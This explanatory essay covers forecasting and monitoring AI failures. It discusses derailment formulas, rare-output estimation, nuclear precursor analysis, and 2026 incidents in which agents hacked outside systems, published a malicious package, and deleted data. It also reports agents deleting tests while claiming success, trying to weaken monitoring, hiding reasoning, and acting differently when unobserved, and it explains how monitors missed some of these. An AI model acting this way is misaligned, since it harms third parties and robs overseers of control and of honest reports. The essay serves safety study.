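On 8 October 2026, the journal *Patterns* published a paper by Johnson and Huo on the formula, according to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*. Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) reports that the formula was correct in 18 of 19 cases. This matches the result on the seven models if two cases near the boundary are excluded, one of which the formula got right. The news reports focus on small chatbots that run offline on phones, which suggests the journal article grew out of a companion manuscript on such devices rather than *Fusion-fission forecasts*.

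It makes sense to use a simple warning formula in offline chatbots, because they have no online filter to catch a bad answer and a phone could calculate a few dot products and show a warning. Johnson told Europa Press that the people most attracted to these chatbots include doctors who cannot send patient data to the cloud, lawyers protecting confidentiality and soldiers without coverage.

The most useful finding in the news reports may be that the order of questions can determine whether a model's answers are acceptable. When the researchers asked the same models the same questions about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm in two different orders, the answers were all undesirable in one order and all acceptable in the other. Testers who start a new conversation for each question could miss this effect. The finding only partly supports the formula, because order could matter under any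 theory in which earlier text influences later answers.

For large commercial chatbots, the evidence is less direct. Johnson and Huo cite tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which researchers posed as users planning violent attacks and gradually escalated their requests. The share of harmful responses ranged from 31% for Claude to 100% for Perplexity. These tests show that chatbots with safety training can still give harmful responses, but nobody used the chatbots' internal vectors to forecast the individual turns. In another comparison, C·(D − B) had the expected sign for all eight prompts examined, but the harmful answers came from ChatGPT and the vectors came from Pythia-12B.

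### Conversations with people who came to harm

The largest dataset in this work is a Stanford collection of chatbot conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Johnson and Huo analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from 3,278 conversations. They used the Stanford researchers' labels to mark messages as undesirable, then estimated what made the next reply more likely to be undesirable.

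| Predictor of an undesirable reply | Odds ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier messages that were undesirable | 4.7 | 3.5–6.4 |
| The user's last message was undesirable | 2.7 | 1.7–4.2 |
| Length of the conversation so far | 1.04 | 0.92–1.17 |

An odds ratio is the factor by which a predictor multiplies the odds of an event. If an undesirable reply had a 10% chance after a harmless message, an odds ratio of 2.7 would raise the chance to about 23%. Conversation length made no clear difference once the other predictors were included, which counts against the idea that chatbots give undesirable replies simply because a conversation is long.

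Johnson and Huo overstate their case when they argue that only an account like theirs explains the order of the three odds ratios. The size of an odds ratio depends on the unit of the predictor. A change from no undesirable messages to all undesirable messages is much bigger than a change in one message, so a larger ratio for the history does not by itself show that the history matters more than the latest message. The analysis also used no internal vectors. It supports the simple observation that undesirable content tends to lead to more of it, which many other theories would predict.

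Undesirable replies clustered together. The correlation between successive replies was 0.09, compared with an average of −0.07 when the researchers shuffled the labels within conversations. With so much data, the clustering is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a correlation of 0.09 is too weak to predict any single reply well. All 19 people were included because they had reported harm so, like histories of collapsed lakes, the data cannot show how often the same pattern appears in conversations that end well.

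Johnson and Huo present the result as a prediction made in advance, because they posted their formula in April 2025, eleven months before the Stanford data became public. But the main text of their 2025 paper covers a turn within one response and does not state these patterns for long conversations. The labels come from the Stanford data, so Johnson and Huo could only decide how to use them after the release. A stricter test would have specified before the release which labels and threshold to use and how many replies to expect before the turn.

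### Someone has to describe the danger

The formula cannot produce a warning until someone defines D. For a medical assistant, Johnson and Huo suggest building D from documented misdiagnoses, and for a legal assistant, from records of lawyers punished for misconduct. A monitor built this way checks for repeats of known failures.

The method does have one advantage over a classifier trained on past incidents, because D requires only a description. A developer could write six phrases about an agent disabling a hospital's power supply even if no agent had ever done so. But developers can't write phrases for a disaster nobody has imagined, and a very broad D, such as "something harmful", would probably lie close to many innocent conversations about harm.

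Actions may also be harder to separate than opinions such as "The Earth is round" and "The Earth is flat", which are opposite answers to one question. For example, an agent that mistakes a production database for a test copy may delete it without its vectors moving towards any description of danger.

### Features that change before behaviour does

Warning signs can also appear while a model is still in training. Training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for its internal causes with a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that breaks the model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

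The researchers compared models before and after such training and found several features that had become more active. One of them, associated with toxic characters in text, had an especially strong effect on behaviour. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. In some models trained on a mixture of good and bad examples, this feature had become more active even though the behavioural tests did not yet detect misalignment.

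This is a better early sign than a correlation, because changing the feature also changed the behaviour. A developer who sees the feature rise can stop before releasing the model, and OpenAI's researchers found that further training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour. But they identified the feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned. The early rise therefore shows that a known precursor can appear before a known problem becomes measurable. A model that became dangerous in another way might leave this feature unchanged.

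The autoencoder itself does not need examples of misalignment, so a developer could list the features that changed most during any training run. That would be closer to a search for unseen failures, but the difficulty with unfamiliar inputs would return, because useful training also changes many features and someone would have to decide which changes were dangerous.

Activation monitors for reward hacking work on a shorter timescale. They read a model's internal state while it writes an answer, so they could stop the model before it submits that answer. Developers usually train these monitors on answers labelled as cheating or honest, so they learn to detect the kinds of cheating in the labels. As with the robot failure detectors, testing whether a monitor can catch a new kind of cheating would require leaving one method, such as editing the test files, out of training.

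### Slowing down in societies of agents

A large group of interacting agents may have the stable state that a single agent on a short task lacks, so critical slowing down could appear in the group's average opinion or level of cooperation. A 2026 test in simulated societies of language-model agents reported lag-1 autocorrelations of 0.958 to 0.993.

If the simple valley equation describes such a society, a disturbance would shrink to 37% of its size in about 23 steps at the lower value and 142 steps at the higher one. This difference is hard to measure. With 100 measurements and a true autocorrelation of 0.958, the typical error of an estimate is about 0.03, nearly as large as the gap between the two values.

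Researchers can use values like these to compare societies, but not, on their own, to predict collapse. A society whose opinions change slowly can have an autocorrelation close to 1 and remain stable indefinitely. To show that autocorrelation predicts collapse, researchers would have to see it rise within a single society before that society collapsed, and count the societies in which the same rise was not followed by collapse.

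### Estimating outputs too rare to observe

A developer might test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating how the model will behave across those billions of queries. The method relies on the fact that a model has some probability of producing a harmful output even when that output does not appear in testing. Researchers can calculate this probability for a specific piece of text by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each token in it.

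Most queries have a negligible probability of producing the harmful output, so the risk comes mainly from the few worst ones. Jones and colleagues take the highest probabilities in a sample and use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from shorter records. They convert each probability p to the score

s = −log(−log p)

and plot the logarithm of the share of queries above each score. Among the highest scores, the points lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives the score that the worst query in a much larger set is likely to reach.

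For example, suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries the highest probability is about one in a million and the tenth highest is about one in a billion. About one query in 100 is then at least as risky as the tenth highest, and about one in 1,000 is at least as risky as the highest. On this scale, a straight line means that each tenfold increase in queries cuts the number of zeros in these odds by the same proportion, here by a third, from nine to six.

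| Number of queries | Likely probability for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 60 |

A test that sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found no harmful output. But among a million queries, the worst query would have a nearly 2% chance of producing the harmful output each time someone sent it.

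Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities of behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemicals and trying to gain power grew predictably with the number of queries, across up to three orders of magnitude. This counts as a forecast because the researchers could compare the extended line with queries they had not used to draw it.

The further the line is extended, the more small errors in the sample distort the forecast. If the tenth-highest probability in the example had been one in 100 million instead of one in a billion, the forecast for a million queries would fall from about 1 in 60 to about 1 in 340. Fitting the line to more than two points helps, but they all have to come from the riskiest queries, and the sample contains few of those.

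More seriously, the method assumes future queries will come from the same source as the sample. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes the model produce the harmful output half the time. A sample of 1,000 has a 1% chance of including such a query, so the line will almost certainly not reflect it, but a million queries will include about ten. Attackers make this worse because they search for such phrases and share the ones that work. A new group of users or a new tool could also change the queries without anybody intending harm.

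The calculation is even harder for agents because the probability of a harmful command depends on everything the agent has seen by then, including web pages and error messages that did not exist during testing. Developers could estimate the risk for a sample of complete simulated tasks, but they would need to simulate the tools and environment well enough for the worst cases to appear.

The method can estimate the base rate of a harmful output, but it does not raise an alarm about a particular run. A developer needs the base rate to work out how many of a monitor's alarms will be real and whether a precaution is worth taking. The method can estimate this rate even for an output that has never occurred, provided that someone has specified the output and the sample contains queries that come at least slightly closer to producing it than the rest.

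## What incidents with deployed agents show about warning signs

In 2026, AI developers published detailed accounts of agents that had broken into real computer systems or interfered with their own monitoring. Readers can see from these accounts which signs were visible before the harm and how early they appeared, but can seldom tell how often the same signs appeared in runs that ended harmlessly.

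### Four break-ins during security tests

In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, assessed four incidents from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. They ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking, as is standard in these tests.

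Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, an internal research model's target machine shut down on schedule. The model then tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into other organisations' systems. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, then downloaded user data and deleted an account.

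| Model | Early sign | Later harm | Actions between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Decided to publish the package, by action 69 | Published it, from about action 1,395 | about 1,330 |
| Internal research model | Finished testing whether the internet was real, action 628 | Broke into outside systems, from action 772 | about 140 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Wrote that the website it had found was real, action 1,820 | Downloaded users' email addresses, from action 1,841 | about 20 |

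In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information. Repeated attempts to abandon an impossible task are a fairly clear sign that something is wrong, and a person could have acted on that sign without knowing what the model would do next.

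There was often enough time to act. Each run lasted at least ten hours, so if Mythos 5 worked at a steady pace, about seven hours passed between its decision and the first publication. Anthropic did not stop any of these runs. Mythos 5's session timed out, the Opus 4.6 version used up its budget, Opus 4.7 lost access to its target, and the research model stopped after recognising a real company's name. PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour. Anthropic found three of the incidents by reviewing old transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. It did not find the fourth, from January, until August.

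### Recognising the signs without hindsight

Anthropic tested whether someone who didn't know the outcome could have recognised the danger. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original model's actions one at a time and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. In the original run, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. For the research model's period of testing, the figures were 66% and 31% respectively.

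The evidence was therefore recognisable, but the model that had to act on it explained it away. The comparison does not give a false-alarm rate, because all the results came from runs that had gone wrong. The copies might also mistake many results from a well-built simulation for real ones.

In the Mythos 5 run, the model acknowledged less often that its actions might affect real systems as the harm approached. Anthropic paused copies of the run at many points and asked about this possibility. Shortly after the model decided to publish the package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. A monitor that looked for growing signs of doubt, as one might look for growing variance before a tipping point, would have rated the run as less risky as it went on.

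Anthropic then tested existing monitors on three of the incidents. Its cyber classifiers look for hacking, its auto-mode classifier checks an agent's actions before they take effect, and its offline monitor reviews transcripts afterwards.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, share of turns flagged | over 40% | over 40% | over 40% |
| Auto-mode classifier, share of actions blocked | 66% | 7% | 55% |
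| Offline monitor, share of actions flagged | about 1% | flagged the incident | about 50% of those in the attack |

The cyber classifiers appear to perform best mostly because they responded to the kind of task. They went off while processing the instructions and flagged many turns before the models had reached the internet. They would have stopped a safe exercise just as quickly. For this reason, Anthropic leaves both the cyber classifiers and the auto-mode classifier out of its hacking tests, the setting where the incidents occurred. This is an example of a high false-alarm rate leading people to switch a monitor off.

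The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's written claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the monitor's input, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. Monitors given the reasoning usually do better than those without it, so removing it everywhere would be a mistake. Running both versions and raising an alarm if either flags an action would have caught this case, but would also produce more false alarms.

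In the research model's case, the offline monitor detected the harm only after it had happened, and it probably would not have raised an alert if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. Anthropic also reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch all these behaviours, but it built them to detect escapes of this kind, so the result is little evidence of whether they would catch an unfamiliar failure.

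Testing before release gave no warning either. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted systems. Yet it considers the underlying behaviour familiar. An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, had reasoned its way into fixing prices in a business simulation, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' login details. So milder failures of the same kind had come first, as those hoping for shared precursors would expect. But nobody had worked out how serious they could become in a different situation.

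### How many harmless runs show the same signs

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The search flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%. A Claude model then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Because almost none of the transcripts contained an incident this severe, 1.9% is also roughly the search's false-alarm rate for such incidents. The search flagged about 2.3 million transcripts for each incident.

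That is acceptable for a search of old records, where a second program does most of the reading, but an operator could not halt an agent on such a sign alone. Internet access is also often legitimate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it access. An alarm for unexpected connections would not have helped there.

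A more informative figure comes from the 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic found the first three incidents among these runs. One incident consisted of four separate runs, so six runs went badly wrong, or about one in 23,500. The risk varies widely between situations. In a simulated exercise that had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in normal use, because the testing program tried to provoke such behaviour. They still suggest that an impossible task combined with an open connection is a far better warning sign than an open connection alone.

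*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions of ordinary work with coding agents. Around 2% of sessions, or about 170, included a severe case of evading a monitor, and about as many included a severe case of misrepresenting success. In one session, an agent deleted a failing test, then reported that it had converted the tests successfully. These cases deserve attention in their own right, but they are so common that almost all of them would be false alarms if treated as warnings of a rare catastrophe.

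OpenAI's internal monitoring was far more selective, raising about 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of trajectories. Finding what such a system misses requires examining runs it did not flag. OpenAI says its checks include audits of current internal traffic, as well as tests on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and deliberate attempts to defeat the monitors.

Individual case reports cannot supply these numbers. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Such reports help other developers recognise a problem, but nobody would have a reason to write one about an agent that showed the same early behaviour and then finished its task normally. Records of collapsed lakes similarly leave out lakes that showed the same early signs but did not collapse.

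### What nuclear regulators record about near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also has few disasters to learn from. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). Severe damage to a reactor core is too rare to study directly, so the programme measures how close lesser events came to it.

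Analysts start with reports that plant operators have to file about faults and unplanned shutdowns, and discard minor events by fixed rules. NRC criteria, for example, exclude the failure of a component that left its backup intact. For each remaining event, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the event would have led to core damage, given what had already gone wrong. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if this chance is at least one in a million, although the threshold is higher for some events.

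Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply. It has two emergency generators, each with a one in 100 chance of failing, and a separate pump with a one in 50 chance. If the core suffers damage only when all three fail, and they fail independently, the probability is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/50 = 1 in 500,000

If one generator was already broken, the probability is 1/100 × 1/50, or one in 5,000. The power cut is the same and the core is unharmed both times, but disaster was 100 times more likely in the second event.

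The programme also scores hidden faults that never caused an event. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists a faulty controller for a generator room's cooling fan at the Catawba plant, which put the generator at risk for 274 days. In such cases, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over the whole period. At the Watts Bar plant, an operator closed the wrong valve and disabled one cooling system while its backup was out for maintenance. The operator or a colleague could easily have made this much worse, but the valve was open again after four minutes and the event did not count as a precursor.

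In 2024 the programme received 165 event reports. Analysts screened out 141, studied the other 24 and found nine precursors. They also found a tenth that had no event report. *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, covers a longer period, with 63,005 events and conditions between 1969 and 2005.

| Probability of core damage above | Number of events |
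|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 262 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 237 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 166 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| 1 in 100 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 3 |

A count of incidents can be misleading because a few events account for most of the risk. Hunter found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A developer could likewise report fewer incidents every year while the total risk grew.

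A comparable record for AI agents might look like this.

| What to record | Nuclear plants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying events | Faults and shutdowns that meet fixed criteria | Every run in which an agent goes beyond its task or permissions, harmful or not |
| Duration of a weakness | Days with a faulty generator | Number of runs with an unintended connection |
| Remaining protection | Backup generators and pumps | Permissions, blocking monitors, human approval, spare copies of data |
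| Closeness to disaster | Probability from a model of the plant | Share of replayed runs that end in severe harm |
| Total exposure | Years of reactor operation | All runs, grouped by model, task and permissions |

The record should also give the step at which each sign first appeared, when a monitor raised an alarm, when a person looked at the alarm and when the harm began. Analysts need these times to calculate lead time. The record should include a random sample of unflagged runs so that analysts can estimate how often the monitors miss warning signs.

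Developers can restart an agent from the middle of a run, an advantage nuclear engineers don't have. Anthropic did this with the research model, starting copies from the moment the original recognised a real company and stopped its attack. Only 5.5% of the copies backed off within ten actions. The original run looked reassuring at that point, but it would get a high risk score in a near-miss record because most copies carried on. Such scores are less exact than they seem, because another model has to imitate the outside systems during the replays.

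The nuclear calculation depends on knowing how a core can be damaged, so a disaster missing from the model adds nothing to the score. Hunter reports that the programme found no new kinds of component failure. That is good news for reactors, but developers can't expect the same of AI agents that change every few months. Hidden weaknesses may be the most useful entries for preventing failures that nobody has seen yet. For example, an unintended internet connection makes many kinds of disaster possible, including some that nobody has imagined, and a developer can close it without predicting which would come first.

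The NRC programme also pools reports from all American nuclear plants. No single AI developer is likely to have enough serious near misses to learn from, and OpenAI's framework is voluntary.

### An agent may react to being watched

An AI agent, unlike an earthquake fault, may behave differently when it is monitored, because it can read about the monitoring or infer it from its surroundings. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 about the effects of its actions, the model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers. The share was 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic does not consider the effect large, but a precursor is harder to measure when it depends on who seems to be reading.

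The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the extreme case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which a capable system has goals that its developers would reject. While they can still switch it off or retrain it, the system has a reason to cooperate, because misbehaving would only frustrate those goals. That reason disappears once the system is powerful enough that nobody can stop it. Bostrom called the resulting change in behaviour a treacherous turn. A long record of good behaviour would then be no reassurance, since a hostile system waiting for that point would produce the same record as a safe one.

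A careless system that misbehaves visibly in 1% of tests has less than a 1% chance of passing 500 independent tests. A strategic system that recognises every test passes all 500, and so does a safe one. A clean record is therefore strong evidence against this kind of carelessness, but it doesn't help distinguish a strategic system from a safe one.

Critics reply that less capable systems would fail visibly first. To conceal bad goals, a system must detect when people are watching, predict what would alarm them and avoid mistakes for a long time. Early systems would probably do some of this poorly. If a system failed to recognise one test in 1,000 and misbehaved whenever that happened, 500 tests would have about a 39% chance of exposing it, and 5,000 tests would have a more than 99% chance.

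The reply is persuasive if abilities improve gradually and developers test each new system heavily, but weaker if a system becomes good at concealment between one version and the next. It also assumes that developers respond to early failures by removing the cause. If they only train away the visible behaviour, later tests will look better whether the system's goals have changed or it has become more careful. Bostrom expected that a history of early failures and successful repairs could make people overconfident.

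The 2026 incidents do not settle the dispute. The Claude models failed visibly, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. This fits the critics' expectation that current systems make visible mistakes. But a model that recklessly pursues its task is not an early version of a strategic one, so its failures are little evidence of how well a strategic model would hide.

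OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. In these cases the agents' written reasoning still revealed what they were doing, and the evaluator METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. Written reasoning therefore worked as a warning sign, at least in the cases OpenAI found.

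Models' written reasoning may not remain a useful source of warning signs. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, and Taylor and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. Models can now solve harder problems without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving something out of their reasoning when testers ask them to, though they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. The tests measured an ability, so they do not show how often models do this unprompted.

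OpenAI attributed part of the change to ordinary improvements in training. Models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing their reasoning down, and later training can increase their control over what they write. Developers would therefore have to give up some capability to keep the written reasoning as informative as it is now, or find other ways to monitor the models.

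A model's activations are another possible source of warning signs, but the evidence from the incidents is weak. Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into written descriptions and applied it to 234 actions for which Mythos 5 had described its surroundings as simulated in its reasoning. For 44 of them (19%), the tool's description indicated that the surroundings were real. The tool sometimes invents things, so some of these descriptions may be wrong. A second tool found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the surroundings as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. Because the difference is small, an alarm based on these signs would go off almost as often without cause.

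AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. Many catastrophes might meet both conditions, but deleting a database meets neither. A record of near misses from 2026 would also need regular updates, because a later model could fail in the same way as an earlier one without showing the same warning sign in its written reasoning.
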